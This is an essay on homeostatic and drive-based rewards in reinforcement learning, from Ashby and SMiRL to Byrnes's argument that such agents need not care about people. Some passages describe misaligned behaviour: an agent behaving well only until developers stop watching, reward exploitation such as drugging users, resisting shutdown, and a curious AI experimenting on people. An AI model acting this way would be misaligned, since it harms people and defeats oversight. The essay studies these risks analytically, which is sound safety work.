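An information-seeking agent could always learn more by building another telescope, but an animal stops eating when it has had enough. The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in the nineteenth century that complex animals can live in changeable surroundings because they keep the conditions inside their bodies steady. In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon named this homeostasis. Human body temperature, for example, stays near 37°C in snow and in summer heat, and people die if it rises or falls too far.

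In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), built a self-regulating device called the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a needle that the others could push off centre. The machine kept its settings while the needles stayed near the middle. When a needle strayed too far, a switch moved that unit to another of 25 random settings, and kept switching until the needle came back. The four units had 390,625 combinations of settings, so the machine could often reach a stable one even after Ashby had interfered with its connections.

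Ashby thought that animals adapt in a similar way. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he described fast reactions to the surroundings and a slower process that changes those reactions whenever a quantity vital to survival leaves its limits. This is close to using homeostasis as a meta-objective, because the slow process leaves the reactions alone only while they keep the vital quantities within limits. But the homeostat had no reward function. Its slow process changed the machine's behaviour directly, by random search.

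### The body and its surroundings

Stability here can mean a steady body or predictable surroundings. A polar explorer keeps a steady body temperature through a blizzard. A prisoner in a bare cell has very predictable surroundings and will starve in them if nobody brings food. The two kinds of stability often go together, since a body is easier to regulate in a heated house than in a storm, and people who write about homeostasis tend to switch between them without saying so.

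They need different measurements. To judge the stability of a body, a designer needs a sensor for each regulated quantity and a set point for it. For a robot these might be battery charge and motor temperature. To judge how predictable the surroundings are, the designer needs only a record of what the agent has observed, and nobody has to choose a target. (A designer could also choose set points for the surroundings, such as the temperature of a greenhouse, and then the mathematics for bodies applies.)

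### Reward as a fall in drive

Physiologists have long had models in which a body corrects a deviation as soon as it senses or expects one, but these models don't explain how an animal learns where to find food. Reinforcement learning explains how it could learn this, but takes the reward as given. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin combined the two by calculating the reward from the state of the body. They built on the work of the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in 1943 that animals learn to do what reduces their needs.

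Each regulated quantity has a current value h and a set point h*. The drive is the distance between the body's state and its set points:

d = (Σ |h* − h|^m)^(1/n)

The sum covers all the regulated quantities, and m and n determine the curve's shape. When both are 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food. Its drive is √(3² + 4²), or 5. A 4-unit meal removes the food deficit and reduces the drive to 3, so the reward is 2. An 8-unit meal would put the animal 4 units over its target for food, leaving the drive at 5 and the reward at 0. Thirst also makes the food less valuable. If the animal were short only of food, the 4-unit meal would reduce its drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4.

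Other choices of m and n make the reward depend on how hungry the animal is. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) lists the effects of making m greater than n, with both above 1. With m = 4 and n = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its deviation. One unit of food is then worth 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal that is 4 units short, but only 4 − 1 = 3 to one that is 2 units short. The hungrier animal would also prefer one certain unit to an even chance of two units or nothing. Two units are worth 16 − 4 = 12 to it, so the gamble is worth 6 on average, which is less than the 7 from the certain unit.

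The formula adds up deviations of different kinds, so it needs weights that determine how many degrees of fever count as much as a missing litre of water. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* points out that evolution has fixed these weights and the set points in animals, whereas a machine's designer has to choose them.

### Why more reward means less deviation

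Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. The reasoning is short. Write d₀ for the drive at the start, d₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. The total discounted reward is

R = (d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

and the total discounted deviation is

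D = d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …

Every drive after the first appears twice in R, first with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

R = d₀ − (1 − γ)D

The agent can't change d₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so the policy with the highest R always has the lowest D.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a drive that starts at 5, an agent that brings the drive to 0 in one step earns 5. One that goes from 5 to 3 and then to 0 earns 2 + 0.9 × 3, or 4.7. One that goes from 5 up to 10 and then to 0 earns −5 + 0.9 × 10, or 4. Without discounting, all three would earn 5, because whatever an agent loses when its drive rises, it gets back when the drive falls. The agent would then have no reason to avoid the third route, even if a drive of 10 left it close to death.

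Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. Their explanation depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If an agent instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step of a fixed lifetime, it would have good reason to avoid the third route even without discounting.

The theorem is about a reward, but it also has a consequence for drive as a meta-objective. If a designer scored agents by their total deviation, the fall in drive would be the fitness-based reward in the optimal reward problem. For a limited agent, an outer loop might well find a different reward function that keeps drive lower than that one does.

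### Acting before the need arises

An agent that learns from this reward can prepare for a disturbance before it happens. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which researchers gave animals the same signal each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature fell significantly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the signal but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

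Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with a simulated agent that could either start warming itself at the signal or do nothing. Doing nothing led to a larger deviation and so a larger penalty. The agent therefore learned to start warming itself at the signal, which a thermostat that responds only after the temperature drops could not have done.

The best policy may even move the body away from a set point for a while. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever. A higher temperature is a deviation, but it helps the body fight an infection and so reduces the total deviation.

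Keeping a body stable takes some knowledge of how the world works. Ashby and Roger Conant argued in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". An agent whose only goal is a stable body therefore has reason to learn where the water is and what the signal means, but it doesn't need to study every pebble on a beach, as a knowledge-seeking agent might.

### SMiRL, or rewarding the familiar

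Keramati and Gutkin mention that drive can also be read as surprise at finding an organism in a given state. A body temperature of 42°C, for example, is far from the set point of 37°C and also surprising, because living people very rarely have it. If the probabilities follow a bell curve centred on the set point, surprise grows with the square of the deviation.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, use surprise to do without set points. Their method, whose name is short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, rewards an agent for being in states like those it has already been in. Each episode starts with an almost empty record. The agent acts and observes a new state s, and its reward is minus the surprise:

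r = log p(s)

where p is a probability distribution (a density, for continuous quantities) fitted to the states seen so far in the episode. The algorithm then adds s to the record and fits p again. After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method adjusts the policy to collect more of this reward.

If a lamp has been on in nine of the ten states so far, the agent gets ln 0.9, or −0.11, for seeing it on and ln 0.1, or −2.30, for seeing it off. The agent also observes the current settings of p and the number of steps so far, so it can tell why the same state earns different rewards at different times and take account of how its record will change. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter puts it in unfamiliar states at first, but every hour it then spends indoors makes being indoors more familiar.

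The experiments tested SMiRL in environments that change regardless of what the agent does. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player completes rows. In two scenarios from the shooter game Doom, *TakeCover* and *DefendTheLine*, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. A simulated humanoid slides towards a cliff, stands on a treadmill that carries it backwards at one metre per second, or balances on a pedestal while objects hit it. SMiRL was compared with two curiosity methods, ICM and random network distillation, and with an "oracle" that learned directly from the task reward.

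After 3,000 rounds of training on Tetris, SMiRL played almost perfectly and no longer lost games. It matched the oracle, whose only reward was a penalty of 1 for losing. An agent that clears rows sees familiar boards, because nearly empty boards look alike while every pile of blocks is different. The curiosity methods made ever more varied piles, and their scores got worse. In Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. Humanoids trained with SMiRL learned to brace themselves at the edge of the cliff and to stay on the pedestal, while those trained with curiosity methods jumped off. These results are averages over six runs for the games and twelve for the humanoid.

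Berseth and colleagues chose these worlds because they suit SMiRL. To measure how well, they recorded the entropy of an agent's states (how varied the states were) under SMiRL and under random network distillation, and subtracted the entropy for an agent that acted at random.

| Environment | Curious agent minus random agent | SMiRL agent minus random agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
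| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| *Gravitar* | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In the first three, the world supplies so much variety that a curious agent can hardly add to it, whereas reducing it takes skill. *Gravitar* and *Berzerk* are older Atari games in which much less happens until the player acts. Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do poorly on most games of that kind. (In the extreme case, which critics call the dark-room problem, an agent could avoid surprise by sitting in an empty room.)

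Avoiding surprise didn't always lead to enough exploration, even in an unstable world. In one maze, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not find the room. With an added bonus for rarely visited states, the agent found it, accepting more surprise early on in exchange for much less later. Adding a curiosity reward also improved the humanoid's walking on the treadmill.

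SMiRL also worked as a bonus added to a task reward. It sped up learning to walk and reduced falls, and it helped more when the record began with eight short examples of walking. In Tetris, when the researchers started the record with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent tried to build one.

The checkerboard shows how a SMiRL agent's targets differ from set points. The agent tries to stay close to whatever is in its record, and the record's contents depend on where the agent starts, unless somebody fills the record beforehand. A humanoid that began every episode lying on the floor would find the floor familiar. The designer's choice of what the agent can observe also matters a great deal, as Berseth and colleagues acknowledge. So SMiRL removes the need to choose targets, but the designer still influences them indirectly.

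### Staying alive as the aim behind other aims

The argument for using homeostasis as a meta-objective starts from the idea that living things have one basic aim and derive their other aims from it. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) take that aim to be avoiding death. They call it a "meta-goal" from which an organism develops particular motives, such as getting energy or escaping predators.

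Horibe and Yoshida use this to criticise research on curiosity. Someone who builds a novelty-seeking agent has already decided that novelty is good, so the agent does not really set its own goals. They suggest giving an agent a body that can die, a reward for keeping that body stable, and a memory. Curiosity and a working knowledge of the world might then develop because they help the agent survive.

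That paper reports no experiments, but *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) tested part of the idea. The agent has one internal quantity, energy, with a set point of 0. Energy falls by 0.05 at every step. The agent can rest or try one of three food dispensers, only one of which is stocked. The stocked dispenser gives food nine times in ten, and each portion adds 0.12 to the agent's energy. At every step, the food has a 1% chance of moving to a different dispenser. The agent dies if its energy reaches 1 or −1. Starting from the set point, it would starve in 20 steps without food, and eating at every step would kill it about as quickly. Drive is the square of the energy level, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive, minus a small penalty for any action other than resting.

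An agent that observed only its energy level could not survive for long unless the food happened to stay in one place. A second agent also observed its last action and had a network with memory. It lived much longer because it could connect the dispenser it had just tried with the change in its energy, and it looked elsewhere when the food moved. It did even better when it could see its last four energy levels together. A third agent, which received its last reward as an extra input, did best and soon reached the maximum lifetime of 2,000 steps. Yoshida froze the networks before testing, so the agents adapted through memory, not further training.

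So an agent can learn to explore without any reward for exploring, if it must explore to survive. This supports the claim that curiosity can arise from homeostasis. But homeostasis was the reward in this experiment, and the agent learned to adapt quickly. No outer loop chose a reward function, so the experiment gives only indirect support for using homeostasis to judge reward functions.

Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid comes closer, because its fitness count measured how long one quantity, hunger, stayed at its target. Selecting for this fitness produced a reward function that penalized thirst, which showed that thirst mattered even though the count measured only hunger.

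Drive is also a practical measure for judging reward functions, because a computer can read it at every step without a person watching, and it gives more information than survival does. Suppose two of Yoshida's agents both live for 2,000 steps, one with its energy always close to 0 and the other with its energy swinging between −0.9 and 0.9. They score the same on survival, but the second agent's drive repeatedly rises to 0.81 while the first agent's stays close to 0. An outer loop could use this difference to select the better reward function long before either agent died.

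### Letting birth and death choose

Several researchers have used survival to select reward functions. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as an outer loop that slowly aligns the reward with fitness, so that an agent that maximises its reward also maximises its fitness. The process may not converge, because the reward functions keep evolving.

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) built a simpler version of their later simulation of prey and predators. It has no predators, and the animals inherit only two reward weights, one for eating and one for moving. Moving uses energy, and a parent gives 40% of its energy to its offspring.

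A positive reward for food evolved from random starting values, as expected. The reward for moving became slightly negative in some cases, like tiredness, and strongly positive in others, which surprised Kanagawa and Doya because it made the animals wastefully active. When food was very plentiful, evolution stopped. In worlds that also had poor or poisonous food, the rewards for those foods were unstable, while the reward for normal food remained stable. Selection seems to fix a reward weight firmly only when getting it wrong harms survival or reproduction.

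The prey-and-predator study included a test with fixed pitfalls instead of predators. An animal that fell into one lost as much energy as ten items of food provided. In all five runs that did not end in extinction, the animals still evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls. Kanagawa and Doya think this was because uneaten food collected around the pits, and a well-fed animal could survive one or even several falls. These reward functions were good by the standard of survival, even though they attracted the animals to something that hurt them.

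The predators' survival was also linked to the stability of their surroundings. When Kanagawa and Doya made hunting easier by giving predators larger mouths, the reward for eating became negative in most runs, presumably because the predators caught enough prey without trying. In a run where the predators had strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey, the prey population collapsed and the predators soon died out. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of eating may have helped predators hunt sustainably. If so, selection favoured a reward function that kept the food supply stable, although no agent had any measure of that supply.

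But survival differs from homeostasis as an objective. In both simulations, an animal with more energy is always less likely to die and more likely to reproduce, so nothing penalises excess. An objective based on drive would give a lower score to an animal far above its set point. The two objectives agree only if too much of a quantity is also deadly, as it was for Yoshida's agent. Evidence about survival as an outer objective therefore supports homeostasis only for such quantities.

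In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025), simulated creatures inherit a set of reward weights and an expectation of how much reward each should bring. They adjust both from experience and pass the adjusted versions on to their offspring. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that it had at first found rewarding, and it responded suitably to new objects. Bailey chose survival as the standard because a modeller who writes down a permanent objective decides in advance how the agents will behave, which may leave them unable to adapt.

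*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) presents a related criticism, that most earlier research on survival used hand-written rewards that did not guarantee survival. It derives a reward function from the aim of surviving, without any search. The resulting objective has the same form as the usual one in reinforcement learning.

### Why bounded aims might be safer

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, argues that homeostatic goals would make AI systems safer. Discussions of AI risk often assume an agent that tries to increase some quantity without limit, such as the number of paperclips in the world. Living things mostly do not behave this way, and Pihlakas thinks they can have too much of nearly everything they need. Someone who drinks far too much water is harmed by the water itself, not just by losing time they could have spent eating. A homeostatic agent would therefore actively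 avoid excess, which is a stricter requirement than limiting its effort.

He proposes giving an agent several aims at once, each with a target, and a reward such as

r = −Σ w · (target − actual)²

where w is the importance of each aim. Squaring makes one large deviation worse than several small ones. With equal weights of 1, missing one target by 4 costs 16, while missing four targets by 1 each costs only 4. The agent does best by attending to whichever aim it has neglected most, and it can't make up for ignoring one aim by overdoing another.

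An agent of this kind could also finish its task. If the task is to make 100 paperclips, it makes about 100. If its other aims are also close to their targets, it then rests instead of searching the universe for further small improvements. Pihlakas accepts that it might still do something very harmful to individual people, but thinks it is less likely to harm whole countries.

He also expects a homeostatic agent to be easier to correct. An agent that maximises one thing has a reason to resist being switched off, but a homeostatic agent has less at stake in any one aim. People can also change its set points, as engineers routinely do with control systems.

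Safety rules can be part of the same formula. An aim such as "disturb the surroundings as little as possible" works as a soft constraint. The agent can trade small violations against other aims, but the penalty for large ones soon becomes too high. Pihlakas says he has used similar methods in work-scheduling software for about fifteen years. He would limit safety aims too, since an AI that had to be completely certain it was safe might spend enormous resources on checking. For aims with no natural upper limit, such as saving money, he recommends diminishing returns, so that each further gain counts for less.

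The proposal is appealing, and researchers have begun to test bounded aims on benchmarks. But it concerns the reward an agent pursues, and its advantages would not necessarily carry over to a meta-objective. An outer loop that scored agents by drive could select a reward function with no upper limit. In Kanagawa and Doya's work, birth and death selected a reward function that gave animals as much reward for the hundredth item of food as for the first. A designer who wanted both a homeostatic meta-objective and a bounded reward could restrict the outer loop to bounded reward functions.

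### Control loops in the brain

In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Beren Millidge argues that brains show an agent can learn by reinforcement while another system adjusts what it finds rewarding. For example, food is attractive when a person is hungry but not when they are full. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors signals from the blood and stomach and signals the neurons that help drive reward learning. Millidge compares it to the controllers engineers use to keep a machine near a target, which apply a stronger correction the further the machine drifts from it.

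Like Pihlakas, he thinks aims an agent can fully satisfy are likely to be safer, because the agent has less reason to gather power. But he is more interested in how easily the brain's aims change. Animals usually dislike very salty water. When researchers deprived animals of salt for the first time in their lives, the animals went straight for the salty water. They had never found it pleasant before, so they could not have learned from experience that they would like it.

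This is puzzling, because a policy trained on one reward function normally needs retraining when the reward changes. Millidge proposes that the brain learns a separate value function for each kind of reward and adds them up, with weights that depend on the body's needs. Suppose going left is worth 3 in food and nothing in water, and going right is worth 1 in food and 4 in water. A hungry animal that weights food at 1 and water at 0.2 values left at 3 and right at 1.8, so it goes left. If it becomes thirsty and the weights swap, left is worth 0.6 and right 4.2, so it goes right at once. The sums are exact only if the animal's later behaviour stays the same, and approximate if its plans change.

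One commenter on the essay reads the salt experiment differently, and thinks the animals imagined how the salt would taste and how they would then feel, which would require a model of the world and not just a sum of values. Another objected to the essay's further idea that an agent could blend whole policies in the same way, because a driver who wants to go both left and right at a junction should not steer somewhere in between.

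For AI, Millidge hopes developers could build similar loops around a trained agent and use them to change its aims without retraining it. He calls the evidence for this in large systems speculative. Such a loop would differ from an outer loop that learns, because the hypothalamus adjusts the weights by rules it already has rather than trying out new reward functions to see which work best.

People also sometimes interfere with these loops. Millidge mentions people with bulimia, who vomit after meals and so get some relief from hunger while absorbing few calories. He suspects many people would remove the loops altogether if they could, so that pleasure never wore off.

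## The case that neither objective makes an AI care about people

An agent could learn everything about a hospital, or keep its own battery charged for years, without minding what happened to the patients. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's reward function produces human motives, thinks this would be the normal case. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that a powerful reinforcement learner will be indifferent to people unless its reward function makes their welfare matter to it, and that nobody yet knows how to write such a function. He still held this view in February 2026, when he published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.)

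### Knowing about people and caring about them

Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. An onlooker can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds him standing there. But these facts give the onlooker no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream. Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't change this. Hunters, for example, work out what animals are thinking in order to kill them.

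Most people react to Ahmed with more than predictions, because they like to fit in. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he thinks more than 95% of people have. Sociopaths lack these drives, and a clever sociopath can understand other people very well without caring about them. Byrnes says psychologists who try to teach sociopaths empathy tend to make them better at faking it.

If he is right, an AI won't start to care about people just because it becomes more intelligent. The goals a reinforcement learner acquires depend on its reward function. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* illustrates this with AlphaZero, which got a reward of 1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If someone swapped the two numbers, the same program would become extremely good at losing.

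Byrnes's argument applies mainly to agents that learn from reward, and it is much weaker for an AI that started with human text. Today's chatbots are an apparent exception, since most are polite and helpful. Byrnes accepts this as some evidence that they really are fairly nice, because they picked up their habits from human text. A language model trained on a kind reply becomes more likely to write one. A robot that watches someone move an arm doesn't learn which signals to send to its own motors, let alone acquire a motivation to copy the person. He thinks the protection that comes from human text fades as developers add more reinforcement learning.

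Byrnes argues that an agent that benefits from following norms in 95% of situations will learn to follow them in those situations and break them in the other 5%. He is answering the objection that cooperation usually benefits an agent, so the agent would get into the habit of it. His answer seems right for an agent that can tell the two kinds of situation apart. A cruder agent might follow the norms everywhere by mistake, but it would be unwise to rely on that mistake as the agent improved.

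### Choosing among bad reward functions

Byrnes also considers Silver and Sutton's proposal to let user feedback adjust the reward function. He imagines a search over 100 weights, each attached to a measurement such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. He thinks every setting of the weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, and he calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". For example, an agent rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise and then drug them to make them sleep. If he is right, a better method of choosing the weights wouldn't help.

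This follows from the optimal reward problem, in which the optimal reward function is only the best of the candidates. It is harder to show that all the candidates are bad. That is plausible if they are weighted sums of measurements, but a neural network that reads the agent's whole history, like the one Zheng and colleagues used, can represent many more reward functions. Byrnes himself thinks a suitable one probably exists. He expects an agent could still exploit whatever data and scoring rule the search used, and offers to show how for any scheme someone writes out in detail. His offer is a fair challenge to designers, but it doesn't prove that every scheme will fail.

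Even if the candidates include a good reward function, the judge has to score it above the others. In the earlier example with two actions, the meta-gradient was 0.0625 × (s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the judge's scores for the actions. Suppose action 1 is helping a person who has fallen, action 2 is exploring the next room, and the score is the number of bits the agent learns. If both actions teach the agent 2 bits, the meta-gradient is zero and the outer loop does nothing to encourage helping. If helping teaches 1 bit and exploring teaches 3, the meta-gradient is −0.125 and the outer loop penalises helping. The same would happen if the score were the agent's battery charge and helping used more power than exploring.

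Developers could watch for such behaviour and edit the reward function by hand, as they do now. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for a while. But an agent that plans well enough will account for the possibility of being edited, and it may behave well for as long as it needs the developers to leave it alone.

### People as subjects and disturbances

A knowledge-seeking AI would value people only as things to learn about. It would have a reason to keep them alive while it could still learn from them, but no reason to spare them a painful experiment.

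An agent that regulates its own body would value people for their effects on that body. A robot that relied on a person to charge it would have a reason to keep that person healthy, but it could lose that reason if it had a solar panel.

People could reduce the reward of an agent that is rewarded for predictable surroundings. Suppose a person is equally likely to do any of eight things each minute. If the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of what it sees, as in SMiRL, it gets ln(1/8), or about −2.08, for each minute it watches this person. If the person is locked in a room and the agent sees the same closed door every time, its reward is close to 0. A kind agent might put up with the interruptions, but this reward gives it no incentive to do so.

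### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk hoped that a curious AI would spare people because they are interesting. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. Scientists have also built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they knew. An AI might likewise let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

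The information-gain calculation supports the point about the rats. The first flip of the coin that was either fair or always landed heads gives 0.31 bits on average. After ten heads in a row, the next flip gives only about 0.005 bits on average, so a curious agent would soon switch to something more informative. People are far more complicated than a coin, so they would hold its interest for longer. But Alexander doubts that leaving human society intact is an efficient way to study it, since the AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles, and run simulations.

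He also doubts that anyone could give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Developers might reward an AI for acting curious and watch it discover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons. But it might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and an empty solar system would be the easiest to know completely. Or it might prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex. An agent that sought information gain wouldn't prefer noise, but the developers would need to be sure that their AI sought information gain.

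Alexander likes Musk's wish to avoid imposing one group's morality on an AI. He would still start with an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a later failure at Musk's company. Its chatbot Grok, which had been instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This somewhat supports Alexander's doubt that developers can give an AI the aim they intend. It is weak evidence of how an agent with real curiosity would treat people, because Grok is a language model that was following a prompt.

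Soares had earlier questioned whether an AI needs to value curiosity at all. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he distinguishes the behaviour that helps an agent understand the world from the drive that produces it in humans, and from our enjoyment of it for its own sake. An AI that wants to fetch coffee will avoid trucks without fearing death, because it can't fetch coffee after being run over. Similarly, it can investigate surprises because what it learns can help it reach its goals. Soares thinks that even an AI with a drive for curiosity would have more efficient ways to satisfy it than keeping people around.

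One commenter goes further and describes robot cats that share everything they learn. A kitten has to play because it can't copy an adult cat's brain, but a new robot cat could start with all the skills of the others. Another commenter objects that an AI may need a curiosity drive while it is still learning, before it can work out when exploring is useful. This seems likely, and it is a good reason to use curiosity in training, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the finished agent will value.

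### Cannell's case for empowerment

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks Byrnes makes human motives more complicated than they are. He believes curiosity and a drive for empowerment are enough to explain most human learning, and that together with altruism they explain most social behaviour.

Empowerment is roughly how many options an agent has. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors, which is the most information the agent could send to its own future observations by choosing what to do:

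E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is what the agent later observes, and I is the information, in bits, that one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If an agent in the middle of a room can move to any of four squares, it has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of its moves hit a wall and leave it where it is, so there are only three possible results and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In a locked cell of one square, it has none. An agent that already knows the whole building has nothing more to learn there, but it can still gain empowerment by getting a key.

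Cannell uses this to explain behaviour that Byrnes attributes to special drives. A baby finds that moving its mouth changes the sounds it hears. This gives it some control, so it keeps practising and learns to speak. Children later discover that influencing other people is useful, and social status measures that influence. Hunger and thirst are too easily satisfied to explain so much learning.

Byrnes replies that people seek revenge out of a burning desire for it, even when it ruins their other plans, and not because they have calculated that a vengeful reputation is useful. He also thinks that curiosity alone could leave an AI studying pebbles, or running a simple program in its head to watch the endless patterns it produces. He thinks human babies avoid this because innate reactions to faces and voices direct their attention to people. Cannell thinks babies hear so much speech that they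 would learn it even without these reactions, and that an AI seeking empowerment would avoid the problem because patterns in its head give it no control over the world.

Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about what an AI would end up wanting. Cannell expects it to absorb human culture and have goals within the human range. Byrnes thinks a programmer could easily give it a drive that no human has had, such as a desire for the programmer's bank balance to rise. Cannell agrees that such an AI would be dangerous, since it could best satisfy that drive by taking control of the account.

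Cannell still accepts the main point of Byrnes's argument. He says curiosity and empowerment are completely unsafe without other drives, and he believes altruism has its own innate component, which designers would have to build. He and Byrnes mostly disagree about how many innate drives people have and how hard it would be to copy the useful ones.

Cannell proposes that an AI should increase people's empowerment instead of its own. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that nearly everyone, whatever else they want, would like at least the option of more health, wealth and power. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) turns a similar idea into a training method, in which an assistant tries to give a person's actions more influence over what happens next. If the assistant unlocks doors so that a person can reach four rooms instead of two, it has increased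 the person's empowerment by 1 bit.

Human empowerment at least involves people, unlike the AI's own knowledge or stability. But people often give up options to get something they want, as they do when they spend money on a holiday, and Cannell admits that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want. He also mostly agrees with a critic who warned that people with more power might use it to make terrible mistakes.

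### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether homeostasis could lead one agent to help another. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach.

In the simplest simulation, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot feed itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low, and it stays low until that agent gets food. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row. An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and its reward is the decrease in its drive.

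Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food. The first had no information about its partner's energy and no stake in it. A second could observe that energy. A third couldn't observe it but had a coupled drive:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The fourth had both the information and the coupling. Suppose the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing food lowers the coupled drive by half of 2.95, or about 1.5. It also carries a 10% risk that the agent's own energy will become low, which adds about 0.3 to the drive on average, so passing is worthwhile. Without the coupling, only the risk remains, and the agent does better to eat even if it can see that its partner is starving.

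The results fit this reasoning. Across 20 training runs for each version, agents without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could see their partner's energy. Agents with coupling kept themselves and their partners alive for much longer. Those that could see their partner's energy learned to pass food when the partner needed it, while those that couldn't see it passed food very often to be safe.

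If the partner starved, the run also ended for the agent with the food, but this gave an uncoupled agent no reason to help. The agent was rewarded when its drive fell, and if it was already well fed, staying alive would not lower its drive any further.

Coupling was also necessary in two larger worlds. In one, the agent had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for an injured partner.

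Animals can't read each other's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent a visible "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent with the food trained a decoder to estimate its own energy from its expression, then used the decoder on its partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five squares, with 95% confidence intervals.

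| What the agent with the food had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| The decoder's estimate of the partner's energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling to that estimate | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling, plus sight of the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling, plus the estimate as an observation | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

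A partner in this world that starts at its set point and never eats starves after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled agents did almost nothing for their partners. Some coupled agents helped even with an untrained decoder. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and cannot fully explain it.

This is good evidence for Byrnes's distinction between knowing and caring, at least in small worlds, but it gives less support to homeostasis as a judge. The researchers wrote the coupling into the reward, and an outer loop that scored only the first agent's stability would not have selected for it. An outer loop that scored both agents' stability might, but then the designer would already have put concern for the partner into the meta-objective. The two agents also had identical needs and expressions, unlike an AI and a person.

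An outer loop might produce social drives, as human evolution did, if agents did better by cooperating. Byrnes points out that these drives would be directed at other AIs in the simulation. Nobody could say in advance whether such an AI would treat people as friends, as enemies or as objects. Cannell is more hopeful, because he expects simulations to include realistic humans.

### Byrnes's work on social drives

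Byrnes would copy only some of the human drives. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes two that might be useful. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that someone we like or admire thinks well of us. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight.

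These rewards depend on the agent's thoughts, which matters because a reward function based only on behaviour can't distinguish an honest agent from a successful liar, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. According to *Reward Function Design*, curiosity is one of the few standard rewards that also depend on more than outward behaviour and the state of the world. Knowledge-seeking agents therefore have the right sort of reward in this respect, but it gives them no reason to care about people.

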